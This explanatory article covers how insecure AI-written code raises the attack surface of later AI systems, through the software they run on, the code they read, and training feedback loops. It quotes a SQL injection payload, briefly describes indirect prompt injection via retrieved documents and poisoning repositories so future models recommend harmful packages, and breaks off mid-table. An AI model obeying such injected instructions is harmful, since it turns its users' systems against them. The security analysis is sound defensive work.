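# How AI-written software changes the attack surface for future AI systems

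## What an attack surface is and how AI-written code reaches later AI systems

A computer system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can try to enter it, influence it or extract data from it. This wording follows the *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. A simple website has a small attack surface, consisting of a login page, a search box and perhaps a form for uploading files. An AI system has a larger one because an attacker can also target the web pages and files the model reads, the tools it can use, the servers that carry its requests, and the data it was trained on.

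Much of this surface consists of ordinary software, and AI models now write a large share of new software. Some of that code contains well-known kinds of security flaws. Later AI systems will run on this code, read it as they work and, in some cases, learn from it. Whether that makes them more open to attack depends on several mechanisms, which require some background on what a security flaw is and how code spreads.

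### A flaw in one line of code

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, a documentation page for the code-hosting company's security scanner, contains a compact example in Python. A website looks up a user by name. To do so it sends its database a request in SQL, the language that most databases accept, and the name comes from whoever is visiting the site. The unsafe version pastes the name straight into the request:

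```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '%s'" % username)
```

If the visitor types `maria`, the database returns Maria's entry and all is well. But a visitor can type anything, quotation marks included. Typing `x' OR 'a'='a` turns the request into this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The visitor's first quotation mark closes the name, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every row, so the request selects the whole table. Security engineers call this SQL injection. Some databases accept several commands in one request, which lets an attacker add a command that deletes the data. MITRE's *CWE-89* demonstrates this with a similar query.

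The safe version differs by a few characters:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = %s", username)
```

Here the program sends the command and the name to the database separately. This is called a parameterised query. The command is already complete when the name arrives, so nothing in the name can alter it. An attacker who tries the same trick only makes the database search for a user literally called `x' OR 'a'='a`. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for programmers, lists parameterised queries as the first defence.

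The two lines behave identically for ordinary names. Both will pass a test that looks up `maria` and checks the answer. Only a name such as O'Reilly, whose apostrophe breaks the unsafe request, would reveal the flaw. The safe form is also easy to get slightly wrong. GitHub's page also labels as "BAD" a third line, which passes the name separately but keeps the quotation marks around the placeholder.

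Security specialists record types of mistake in one public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE hosts. SQL injection is number 89 in the CWE and ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). Specialists record particular cases in another public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), where each entry ties one vulnerability to specific versions of a product. According to NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US government's vulnerability database, a weakness qualifies for an entry only if exploiting it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability.

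A weakness becomes a vulnerability only where an attacker can exploit it. The pasted-in query is a CWE-89 weakness wherever it appears, but in a script that only its author runs, it may never do any harm. On a public login page, any visitor could exploit it. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) give this caution about their own tests of code models in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The same caution applies to most published figures on AI-written code.

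Those figures usually come from static analysis, in which a program inspects source code for flaws without running it. Under one rule documented on GitHub's page, the scanner traces text from a user through the program and raises an alert if that text reaches a database query unprotected. According to OWASP's *Source Code Analysis Tools*, these tools can scan large amounts of code repeatedly and are good at finding SQL injection. They are much weaker at finding faulty login checks, errors in rules about who may see what, and misused cryptography, and they raise many false alarms. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that code is free of those harder-to-detect flaws, and someone still has to check whether an attacker could exploit what an alert reports.

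### How programs and code models come together

A program contains far more code than its developers wrote. They list the names of the shared components, or packages, they need, and an installer downloads these from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Those packages usually depend on others, which the installer also downloads. A flaw in one package is present in every program that installed the affected version, until someone upgrades. People may keep installing a package after its makers have abandoned it. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a small program that connects AI models to a database and has an SQL injection flaw. Anthropic, which made the program, deprecated it in July 2025, but npm was still recording 21,000 downloads a week in August. Because installers find packages by name, attackers can also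 register package names that models have invented, a practice known as slopsquatting.

Developers train a code model in several stages. In pretraining, a neural network processes a huge collection of text and code, called the training corpus, and adjusts its weights (internal numbers) to get better at predicting each next fragment, or token, from the ones before. It learns whatever patterns are common in the corpus, both good and bad. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the network on example requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes human preferences as a common basis for the score. Code can also be scored with less human effort, because a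 computer can run it and check the result.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) documents these stages for one openly available model. The team, part of the Chinese company Alibaba, collected code in 370 programming languages from GitHub, along with code reviews and pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project). For part of the fine-tuning data, the team filtered candidate answers for correctness and security. For the later training on checkable tasks, it took real bug fixes, rebuilt each project as it stood before the fix, and used a script that ran the code to check whether the bug was gone. It also planted new bugs in existing projects, kept only those that made the projects' own tests fail, and ended up with about 800,000 tasks.

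A check of this kind scores only what it tests, so if the tests only look up `maria`, the pasted-in query and the parameterised one get the same score. Ji and colleagues made a related complaint in 2024, that developers seldom used security as a benchmark when training code models and mostly aimed at tests of whether the code works. The Qwen Team's security filter is a partial exception.

### Three routes to a later AI system

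Suppose a model writes the pasted-in query today and a programmer accepts it. The query can affect a later AI system that runs on it, reads it while working, or is trained on it.

**Running on the code.** A language model in use depends on conventional software, such as gateways that check who is calling, databases that hold conversations and passwords, and programs that let the model search or send mail. A flaw in any of these is a flaw in the AI system, however good the model is. LiteLLM, a gateway through which companies send requests to models from many providers, had the flaw in the example. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, explains that the gateway checked each caller's access key against its database, and that some versions pasted the key into the command for one query. An attacker with no account could send a specially made key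 and read the database, which also put at risk the credentials that the gateway managed for its users. The fix, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-391*, a Python package advisory, was to pass the key as a separate parameter.

These records contain no evidence that an AI model wrote the LiteLLM query, but the case shows how a textbook mistake in a registry package can end up underneath other people's AI systems. How much damage such a mistake can do varies between installations. In LiteLLM's own notice, *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer say it depends partly on the gateway's exposure to outside networks and its database permissions. Version 1.83.7 fixed the flaw, and later versions include the fix.

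**Reading the code while working.** A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes software over many steps with little supervision. Before changing a project, it loads parts of the existing code into its context, the text the model can use as it works. The context can hold many files at once; the Qwen Team, for example, trained its model on stretches of up to 262,144 tokens. If the pasted-in query is among those files, the agent may take it for the project's normal style and write the next query the same way, or it may notice the flaw and repair it. The model's weights don't change in either case, and the same model could write a safe query in a different project an hour later. The influence lasts beyond the session only if the agent saves what it wrote.

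Text in the context can also carry instructions. Ji and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands for a model in a web page or document that the model will retrieve. This resembles SQL injection, since in both cases a machine treats data as a command. Databases can keep the two separate with parameterised queries, but a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Ji and colleagues warn that it may be unable to tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones.

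One kind of injection can lead to the other. An insecure query may let a stranger insert text into a database whose contents an agent later trusts. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* raises this concern about another of Anthropic's database connectors, which developers had copied more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it. Anthropic had offered the connector as a demonstration, not for production use, so the number of copies doesn't show how many systems are at risk.

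**Training on the code.** The query takes more steps to reach a later system this way. The programmer has to publish it, a developer has to collect it, and it has to survive the removal of duplicates and poor-quality files. Even then, a single query has almost no effect, because pretraining picks up frequent patterns. Pasted-in queries would have to be common enough in the corpus to change what the model writes, and the change would have to last through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues write that "today's outputs are likely to become tomorrow's training data", but they said in 2024 that nobody knew how this would affect later models. The training feedback loop is the cycle in which developers publish, collect and train on AI-written code. One concern, broader than security, is model collapse, a loss of quality and variety over repeated rounds.

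The route through published code is long and slow. The Qwen Team's corpus ended on 30 September 2025 and its report appeared in March 2026, so a query published in October 2025 could not have reached that model through the corpus. Developers also use a shorter route, training one model on another's output without anyone publishing it. The Qwen Team used a larger model of its own to rewrite web pages, write questions and answers, and work through programming tasks, then trained the new model on the results. Developers choose this material and can check it before training, which is harder to do with code from GitHub.

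An insecure query in the corpus does not necessarily teach a model to write insecure code. Pull requests often contain a flaw next to its repair, and the Qwen Team turned such pairs into exercises in which the model is given the code before the change and has to produce the edit. A model that sees the pasted-in query replaced by the parameterised one, under a title such as "fix SQL injection", could learn the difference. The effect depends on how often the flaw appears alone and how often it appears with its correction. Outsiders can rarely find this out because, as Ji and colleagues point out, developers disclose little about what their training data contains.

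### Exposure and security skill

Warnings about AI-written code often merge two questions. One is about exposure, meaning whether the later AI system is easier to attack. The other is about security skill, meaning whether the later model is worse at recognising flaws and avoiding them in the code it writes. The answers can differ. A model might easily spot the flaw in the LiteLLM query and still serve customers through an old version of LiteLLM, where an attacker can steal the credentials without involving the model. Another model might paste user text into every query it writes, but an attacker has little to attack if that model runs on an isolated machine with no secrets and no network connection.

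Flawed software beneath an AI system affects how exposed the system is to attack, but not the model's skill. Training mainly affects skill, but it can also create exposure. Ji and colleagues note that attackers could plant malicious code in public repositories so that a future model recommends a harmful package. If that works, the training corpus has become part of the attack surface. Code in the model's context can expose an agent to hidden instructions. It can also make a capable model temporarily write worse code, which an observer could easily mistake for a lack of skill.

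A model with poor security skills writes flawed software, which leaves later AI systems that run on it more exposed to attack. A more skilled model can find and repair flaws in existing software, but this does not necessarily reduce overall exposure. Ji and colleagues observe that code models are more useful with broad permissions, but that these permissions also let attackers get in through the models. If a company gives a more skilled model access to more of its systems, it may have fewer flaws, but each remaining flaw could do more damage.

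To judge exposure, researchers have to examine deployed systems and find out which versions they run, who can reach them, and what an intruder would find inside. They can test a model's skill in a laboratory by giving it code to write or review. A poor test result does not establish that any deployed system is open to attack, and a break-in at a company that uses AI may not reflect the model's skill.

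## Three views of where the danger lies

Most people who study AI-written code agree that much of it is insecure, but they disagree about how this could harm later AI systems. In November 2024, Ji and colleagues made an early attempt to classify the risks, sorting them into three categories: models write insecure code, models are open to attack and manipulation, and their widespread use has downstream effects on security, such as feedback loops in the training of future AI systems.

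Writers have since stressed different parts of that map. Some expect insecure code to compound as each generation of models trains on flawed code written by the last. Others reply that developers already have the means to break this loop. A third group worries mainly about the software that people and agents use today, which would be dangerous even if no model ever trained on it.

### Insecure code compounds through training

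The argument for compounding has four premises:

1. Code models pick up insecure habits from the code in their training corpus.
2. They therefore write insecure code, and programmers publish much of it.
3. Review catches too little of this code before publication, and catches less as AI takes over the reviewing.
4. Developers collect the published code and train the next models on it.

If all four hold, later models will be worse at security than they would otherwise have been, and the shortfall will grow with each round.

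The claim that models learn flaws from their data has the widest support. Ji and colleagues note that public repositories contain human-written code with known vulnerabilities and mostly do not enforce secure practices. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, call vulnerabilities in the training data a key cause of insecure output, and *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, an opinion article by a regional technology chief at the security company Veracode, gives an example. Java was running on servers before most programmers knew about SQL injection, so old Java code should be full of queries vulnerable to it, and Veracode found that models do worse in Java than in other languages. This explanation is plausible, but the article infers the flaws in the training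 data rather than counting them.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that, to a first approximation, every model trained on similar data makes the same coding errors. If so, a company gains little security by switching models, and a second model reviewing the first one's code may miss the same flaws.

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) develops the premise about review. A change to a software project normally has to compile, pass tests and satisfy a human reviewer. These checks are useful because they are independent of the author, so their standards don't drop when the author's work gets worse. But AI tools now produce changes faster than people can review them, and AI is doing more of the reviewing. Song and colleagues expect future repositories to contain code that AI has both written and approved. If the reviewer is the same model as the author, or a closely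 related one, its standards may drop along with the quality of the code.

If a reviewer approves unsafe code as often as safe code, the review does not reduce the share of unsafe code in the training data. Suppose that one in ten of a model's database queries is the unsafe, pasted-in kind, and that the reviewer approves 80% of both the safe and the unsafe queries. One in ten of the approved queries is still unsafe, so a model trained on them learns from the same mixture as before. Song and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also show that an AI reviewer whose judgements stay close to a fixed outside standard avoids this problem. Their recursive training experiments measured whether programs worked, so applying the argument to security is an inference.

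Supporters of this view differ on how bad the outcome will be. Radware's *Synthetic Vulnerabilities*, a security company's blog post, calls the loop the "Ouroboros Effect" and predicts a permanent decline. The Veracode executive in TechRadar describes stagnation, and blames old public code that changes little and to which developers increasingly add AI-generated code. Ji and colleagues are even more cautious. They note that the earliest code models learned almost entirely from human work and that later ones will not. If AI tools make different kinds of mistakes from people, new classes of vulnerability could become common, and later models could learn those too.

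But flat security scores are weak evidence for a loop. They would also be flat if developers had focused on making code work, which the Veracode executive also says they have done.

### Developers can break the loop

The compounding argument depends on every one of its steps, and critics have proposed three ways to prevent one of them: keep the older human code, filter the new code, and give models something better to learn from than other people's programs. If any of these works well enough, AI-written code on GitHub need not make later models less secure.

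The case for keeping older data comes from the debate over model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions of collapse, some concerning a model's average error and others its loss of rare material. Many of the alarming results came from studies that discarded all existing data after each round and trained the next model only on the output of the last. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that real developers do not work like this, because new synthetic data accumulates alongside the old human data.

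If a corpus starts with a million human-written files and each generation of models adds another million, only a tenth of the files are human after nine generations, but all of the original million are still there. Schaeffer and colleagues cite mathematical results in which a model's average error stays bounded under these conditions, even as the human share shrinks towards zero. Some of these results also require that the production of AI data not accelerate too quickly. The researchers add that the leading laboratories already hold large collections of human data from earlier years.

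Even when each generation replaces the data of the last, total collapse may be very slow. In one simple model examined by Schaeffer and colleagues, the expected number of generations before every output is identical is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy, a measure of variety. At the scale of the public web, that would mean trillions of generations. But they concede that rare patterns will disappear sooner, and that nobody knows how many or how fast. *Context Collapse* (2026), a later review, likewise concludes that careful accumulation of data can prevent catastrophe but that synthetic data still causes problems. This could matter for security because, if only a few human projects show the safe way to use an obscure library, a model could lose that knowledge with almost no change in its average error.

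A more basic problem with relying on old human code is that much of it is insecure. Schaeffer and colleagues treat this code as protection against collapse, while the Veracode executive treats it as the source of the trouble. Both could be right, since a model can keep all the variety of human programming, including its SQL injection flaws. For security, then, the argument that the loop can be broken depends mostly on filtering and better training signals.

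Laboratories do filter their training data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese model, describes removing mass-produced and templated pages from web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, though it describes this only for web pages, not for code. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes a policy of using only as much synthetic data in the middle stage of training as the model needs for common tasks, because too much can narrow its responses. Both measures aim at quality and variety. A security filter would have to look for flaws. Xia and Alalfi propose one that keeps only functions in which static analysis finds no vulnerability. They accept that models learn flaws from their data but are hopeful, since cleaner data should then produce safer models.

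The more ambitious proposal is to depend less on imitation. In a project led from Meta, *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that agents trained on human examples mostly learn to replay what human programmers did. They gave one model two jobs. In the first, it breaks a real software project by removing code or undoing past changes, and weakens the project's tests so they no longer catch the fault. In the second, it receives the tests that would expose the fault and tries to repair the code. A computer scores the repair by running the tests. The reward for making a bug is highest when a few repair attempts succeed but most fail, which keeps the exercises difficult as the model improves.

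This training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, by 10.4 points. The gain supports the idea that a model can learn a lot from running code, in which case the quality of the code it once imitated may matter less. But the method still starts from a model trained on existing code, and it needs real projects to break and inherits their standards. Code that pastes user input into a query can pass ordinary tests, so developers would have to add tests that attack the program to teach security this way.

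### The danger is in software already in use

Many security practitioners conclude that later AI systems will be easier to attack, however carefully their developers choose the training data, because those systems will run on and read software written by AI tools. They argue that these tools produce code faster than people can check it, that some of this code is flawed, and that agents install packages and act on files with little verification.

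One form of the problem is "slopsquatting", in which an attacker registers a package name that a model has invented. The attacker needs no influence over the model's training. According to Socket, a software security company, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, which runs the package registry PyPI, coined the word, and Andrew Nesbitt of the package-tracking service Ecosyste.ms popularised it.

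Researchers at TrendAI, another security company, watched an agent make up a convincing package name. The build crashed because no such package existed. If an attacker had already registered the name, the installation might have succeeded, and nobody would have had a reason to investigate. Aikido, which also sells security tools, reports that an invented name can spread without an attacker. Its researcher Charlie Eriksen found agents trying to run a non-existent package called react-codeshift, and registered the name in January 2026.

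Flaws in AI-written code may also be harder to clean up than older ones. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated projects, and suggests that these projects share a model rather than a maintainer. The maintainers of a shared package can publish one fix and one advisory for everyone who uses it. But if a model has written the same flaw separately into a thousand programs, there is no common package to upgrade, and each owner has to find the problem alone. An attacker can search for the same pattern everywhere. The paper adds that flaws last longer and spread further where review is shallow.

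People could review AI-written code less carefully if they assume it is secure. Ji and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 537 technology workers and managers in which 76% thought AI code was more secure than human code, though they note that studies disagree on whether people with AI assistants write less secure programs. They also worry that companies that employ fewer programmers because coding is faster may lose the people who apply patches, update packages and watch for faults, just as the amount of code to maintain grows. Large organisations should cope better than small ones. The same tools could also help a careful company tidy up its old code, so more AI coding need not mean a larger backlog.

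### What the three views disagree about

The practitioners' view is compatible with either of the others. Clean training data doesn't fix the software a model runs on, and if insecure code does compound through training, it will add to the flaws in live software. Ji and colleagues take both dangers seriously.

The direct conflict is over training, and it is limited. Song and colleagues conclude that stable recursive training needs checks from outside the model, and the tests that Wei and colleagues run are roughly such checks. Both sides can agree that a loop with no outside checks is risky. They disagree about whether the checks developers use are good enough, and whether those checks detect insecure code or only broken code. The answer also affects priorities. Someone who fears compounding will want to clean training data first, while someone who fears live software will start with code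 review and limits on what agents may install.

Six factual questions would go a long way towards settling the matter:

1. How much new code do AI models write, and how much of it runs where an attacker can reach it? The practitioners' argument loses much of its force if most of it sits in test files and private scripts.
2. How often is AI-written code vulnerable, compared with human code for the same tasks? At equal rates, sheer volume could still overwhelm reviewers, but adding AI code to a corpus would not make the average file less secure.
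3. How often do agents install hostile packages, follow hidden instructions or copy flaws from the code they read?
4. How much AI-written code gets into training corpora, and do developers' filters remove the insecure part of it?
5. Does training on insecure code make a model write more of it, and does the effect last through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?
6. Are newer models getting better or worse at security? A steady decline would favour the compounding view. Improvement would count against Radware's prediction of permanent decline, but the loop could still be slowing progress that would otherwise have been faster.

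## How much AI-written code there is and how much of it matters

GitHub's annual review, *Octoverse* (2026), reports that AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of new pull requests on the platform in September 2026, up from 17% in March. That came to about 110 million pull requests, roughly six times the March number. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub said activity picked up around June, as models improved, agent tools spread and more agents ran in the cloud, but it did not credit any single cause.

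AI-written code is a large part of new software. It is harder to say how much more software exists as a result, and how much of the AI-written code could affect a later AI system. Maintainers reject some pull requests, some accepted code never reaches a user, and some released code runs where no attacker can access it.

### Which growth figures are comparable

GitHub's statistics use three main units. A commit is a saved change to a project. A push uploads one or more commits to GitHub. A merge adds a pull request, which is a proposed set of one or more commits, to the project. In the year to 30 September 2026, GitHub logged 34.3 billion commits, 17.9 billion pushes and 1.3 billion merged pull requests. These counts don't measure the amount of code, since a commit can change one character or ten thousand lines.

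People often mix these units up, including people at GitHub. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reported nearly 1 billion commits for 2025. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (Xu, Zamora and colleagues, 2026), which used GitHub data for the World Intellectual Property Organization, reported close to 5 billion for the same year. GitHub's engineers reported 7.38 billion for September 2026 alone, which Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* described as a sixfold rise in a year. Compared with the *Octoverse* total, the annual rate of commits would have risen almost ninetyfold.

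The total of nearly 1 billion counts pushes, not commits. The 2025 *Octoverse* reports 986 million commits, but it also gives an average of 82.19 million code pushes a month, which adds up to the same 986 million over a year. Williams (2025) correctly calls them pushes in *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*, a post on GitHub's blog.

GitHub's older count of pushes doesn't match its newer one. The older count's record month was August 2025, with nearly 100 million pushes. *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* (Smith, 2026) uses the newer count and reports 690 million a month at about that time. This sevenfold gap must come mostly from a change in what GitHub counts. The older count may have left out most private projects, which received 81.5% of all contributions in 2025. EconoTimes notes that the 2026 totals generally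 include both public and private repositories, and that GitHub recalculated its push totals for earlier years to match.

The WIPO series uses yet another measure, the total commit pushes that public projects in each country send and receive, excluding automated activity that produces nothing useful. It is reasonable to use the series to track its own growth, which averaged about 19% a year from 2019 to 2025, but it can't serve as a baseline for GitHub's 2026 figures.

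This also refutes the widely quoted claim that GitHub commits rose fourteenfold. In April 2026 Willison (2026) quoted Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, who compared 1 billion commits in 2025 with 275 million a week, a pace of 14 billion a year. The weekly figure is about 1.2 billion a month, which fits the newer push series. Monthly pushes in that series had risen by about 70% since the previous autumn.

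The same confusion probably affects a figure from Vladimir Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer. In *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), he wrote that monthly commits had grown from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion. If those were commits, the number would have had to jump to 7.38 billion within about a month. His numbers are much more consistent with the engineers' figures for pushes, which reached 3.35 billion a month.

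The following comparisons appear to be like for like:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits, full year | 12.9 billion | 34.3 billion | 2.7 times |
| Commits, September against September | under 1.5 billion (implied) | 7.38 billion | more than 5 times |
| Pushes, one month against a year earlier | 0.69 billion | 3.35 billion | 4.9 times |
| Merged pull requests, full year | 519 million | 1.3 billion | 2.5 times |
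| Contributions to public projects, full year | 1.12 billion | 2.5 billion | 2.2 times |

The last two rows are slightly mismatched because GitHub's reporting year ended in August in 2025 and in September in 2026. Monthly growth is much higher than annual growth because the surge came late in the year. September alone accounted for more than a fifth of the year's commits.

Commit counts also exaggerate the growth in finished work. *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development* (Celenza, 2026) explains that an agent working in a tight loop "commits or checkpoints after nearly every action", whereas a person usually commits when a piece of work is done. Smith reports that merges grew nearly fourfold over the year in which monthly commits grew more than fivefold, so commits per merge must have risen by at least a quarter. Merges are the better measure for security because a merge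 normally makes a change part of a shared project, but merge counts miss the many small projects whose owners push changes directly.

### How much of the code AI writes

The 40% figure counts pull requests whose first draft came from an agent that GitHub could detect, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. It doesn't measure how much of the code AI wrote, because a person may rewrite most of a draft before merging it, and a pull request outside the 40% may consist entirely of code that a programmer copied from a chatbot. GitHub therefore describes detected agent use as a floor.

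The published figures suggest that the true level could be well above the detected minimum. If the 110 million pull requests with a detected agent made up more than 40% of the September total, that total was below 275 million. The same arithmetic gives a total of about 108 million for March. Pull requests with no detected agent would have risen from about 90 million to as many as 165 million in six months. The totals don't show whether people proposed far more changes of their own, perhaps with AI tools that suggest code as they type, or GitHub failed to detect many agents.

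Researchers studying particular projects can look for labels on individual commits. Git, which stores the commits, records an author and a message for each one, and some agents sign their work with their own account or add a line naming themselves as co-author. Counting these labels is easy and produces few false positives, but it misses a lot of AI-written code. Developers can switch the label off, and code pasted from a chat window or accepted from an autocomplete tool usually has none. When a maintainer squashes a pull request into one commit, the label may disappear along with the original messages.

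Labelling also varies between tools and projects. An agent that signs every commit will look more common than one that signs none, and a project that requires disclosure will look more dependent on AI than one where contributors hide AI code because it is banned. A rise in labelled commits could therefore reflect more AI use, better labelling or a change in which tool is popular. Other researchers train detectors to recognise AI code by its style, which avoids the need for labels but introduces other errors.

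### How much of it reaches users

Merges appear to have grown more slowly than pull requests. In 2025, GitHub users created 47.5 million pull requests a month and merged 43.2 million, or about nine in ten. By September 2026 they were creating perhaps 220 to 275 million a month, assuming that the agents' share was between 40% and 50%. If merges rose fourfold from their 2025 average, they would have reached around 170 million a month, or closer to seven in ten, although many of the newest pull requests may still have been waiting for a decision.

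The gap between coding activity and finished software may be wider still. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

Much of the extra code may never ship, because developers discard it, rewrite it or leave it in unfinished projects. In that case, the amount of code that attackers can reach has grown by closer to 30% than 180%. Alternatively, developers may ship most of the extra code in slightly more releases. With 2.8 times the activity spread over 1.3 times the releases, each release would contain the product of about 2.2 times as much activity as before. Counting releases would then miss most of the growth in code that attackers can reach.

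The result for downloads is more reassuring, because a flaw in a package that nobody installs is of little use to an attacker. If AI mainly helps people publish more packages for the same number of users, many of those packages will have few users or none. In an April notice about outages, GitHub (2026) put the number of new repositories at 20 million a month, about twice the average for 2025. Many of these are presumably experiments.

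AI-written code reaches established projects as well as throwaway ones. In 2025 GitHub compared public repositories in which its own coding agent had opened a pull request with a random sample in which it had not. The repositories with agent activity tended to be older and larger, and to have more stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like. This early study covered only one agent and about a million pull requests, but it suggests that agents were already changing the kind of established project that other software depends on.

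Whether code is public or private also matters, but it doesn't determine whether the code is exposed. A company's private payment service may accept requests from anyone on the internet, and a student's public homework may never run again. The 2.2-fold rise in public contributions is probably the relevant growth figure for the training route, though it includes things other than code, such as bug reports.

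### Whether reviewers can keep up

Someone is supposed to check code before it reaches users. *GitHub's 36M New Developers in 2025 Signals Open Source Growing Pains Ahead* (Hiller, February 2026) reported on a GitHub analysis that found a widening gap between the number of people contributing to open-source projects and the number maintaining them. Low-quality, automatically generated pull requests made this worse by taking up maintainers' time. An agent can produce such a pull request in minutes with almost no effort from the person who requested it, but a maintainer still has to read it to find out that it is useless.

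Agents' pull requests may also take longer to review. According to Rojas, about 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of those without a detected agent. The difference is modest, but reviewers can more easily miss something when a change spans several files. For example, a reviewer may notice a missing login check only after reading both the page a visitor requests and the file that decides who may see it.

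Discussion seems to have been thinning even before the 2026 surge. Between 2024 and 2025, new pull requests per month rose by 20% and new issues (bug reports and requests) by 11%. The number of comments on them barely changed, so each item received about 15% fewer comments on average. GitHub warns that these observations do not establish a cause. Comments are also a crude measure of care, because a reviewer can read a change closely and approve it without commenting, and an automated tool can leave a dozen comments that nobody reads.

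The best evidence against a collapse in quality comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026), which followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted, or undid, did not rise.

The steady share of reverted changes counts against the idea that developers can only go faster by letting in more broken code, although twice as many changes still means twice as many reverted ones. It is weaker evidence about security, because developers usually revert a change when something has visibly gone wrong, such as a crash or a failed payment. The pasted-in database query could sit in the product for years without anyone reverting it.

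### Why volume matters at a constant flaw rate

The effect of volume is easiest to see in a simple formula:

exposed flaws = code shipped × flaw rate × share of flaws that review misses

An imaginary company ships 1,000 changes a month. 5% of the changes contain a security flaw when they are written, and reviewers miss 40% of those flaws, so the company exposes 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 20 new flaws a month. The table shows what happens when it adopts AI tools. The two growth rates come from Demirer, Musolff and Yang, and every other number is invented for illustration.

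| Scenario | Changes shipped | Flaw rate | Missed by review | New exposed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 5% | 40% | 20 |
| Output grows with releases (30%) | 1,300 | 5% | 40% | 26 |
| Output grows with coding activity (180%) | 2,800 | 5% | 40% | 56 |
| As above, with overloaded reviewers | 2,800 | 5% | 60% | 84 |

In the second and third rows, AI code is as safe as the code it joins, but the number of exposed flaws still rises in proportion to output. To get back to 20 flaws while shipping 2,800 changes, the company would have to cut its flaw rate to about 1.8% or miss only about 14% of flaws in review. Moderate improvements in both would also work, because the three terms multiply. If AI code had a higher flaw rate than human code, as many of the published tests suggest, there would be more exposed flaws to begin with.

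The formula assumes that AI-written code adds to the code people write. If an agent writes a change that a person would otherwise have written, output stays the same and only the flaw rate and the quality of review matter. The formula also treats all changes as equal in size. If agents make larger changes, the flaw rate per change could rise even if the rate per line does not.

Repairs are also left out, even though the number of flaws open at any moment depends on how long each one lasts as well as how fast they arrive. According to the 2025 *Octoverse*, the average time to fix a critical vulnerability fell from 37 days to 26, or about 30%. If fix times fell that much for every flaw, the number of open flaws would drop slightly if arrivals rose 30%, but would roughly double if arrivals rose 180%.

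Fix times understate how long flaws last, because they cover only flaws that somebody has found. Many available fixes also go unused. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing upgrades to vulnerable or outdated packages, opened about 40 million pull requests in 2025, and developers merged about 14 million. Projects that let the tool merge its own proposals fixed vulnerabilities more consistently than those that waited for a person. Automation can therefore get flaws fixed sooner as well as create more of them, and the balance will probably vary a great deal between projects.

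A worldwide total of exposed flaws would still be of little use for judging the risk to any one AI system. A company that runs a model behind a gateway such as LiteLLM becomes more exposed if the gateway, or a package it depends on, accepts changes faster than its maintainers can check them. A million new hobby projects published by strangers would not add to that company's risk. The most useful figures would therefore be, for each of the few thousand packages on which most AI systems depend, how many changes it accepts, how many of those AI wrote and how many people review them.

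## How often AI-written code is vulnerable

Published estimates of the share of AI-written code that contains a security flaw range from about 12% to more than 60%. Much of this spread comes from how researchers choose and test the code, so no single study provides the flaw rate in the formula above.

*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* cites several of the older figures. Majdinasab and colleagues found flaws in about 27% of the code they tested from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. Fu and colleagues found them in nearly 30% of Python snippets and 25% of JavaScript snippets, and a study of nine models writing in C found them in 62% or more of the code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) cites a study by Pearce and colleagues that found flaws in roughly 40% of the code Copilot wrote in security-relevant situations.

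The table lists these results alongside newer ones from *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025), *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026, a report for the security company IOActive), and the code-scanning company Veracode.

| Study | Code tested | Share with a flaw |
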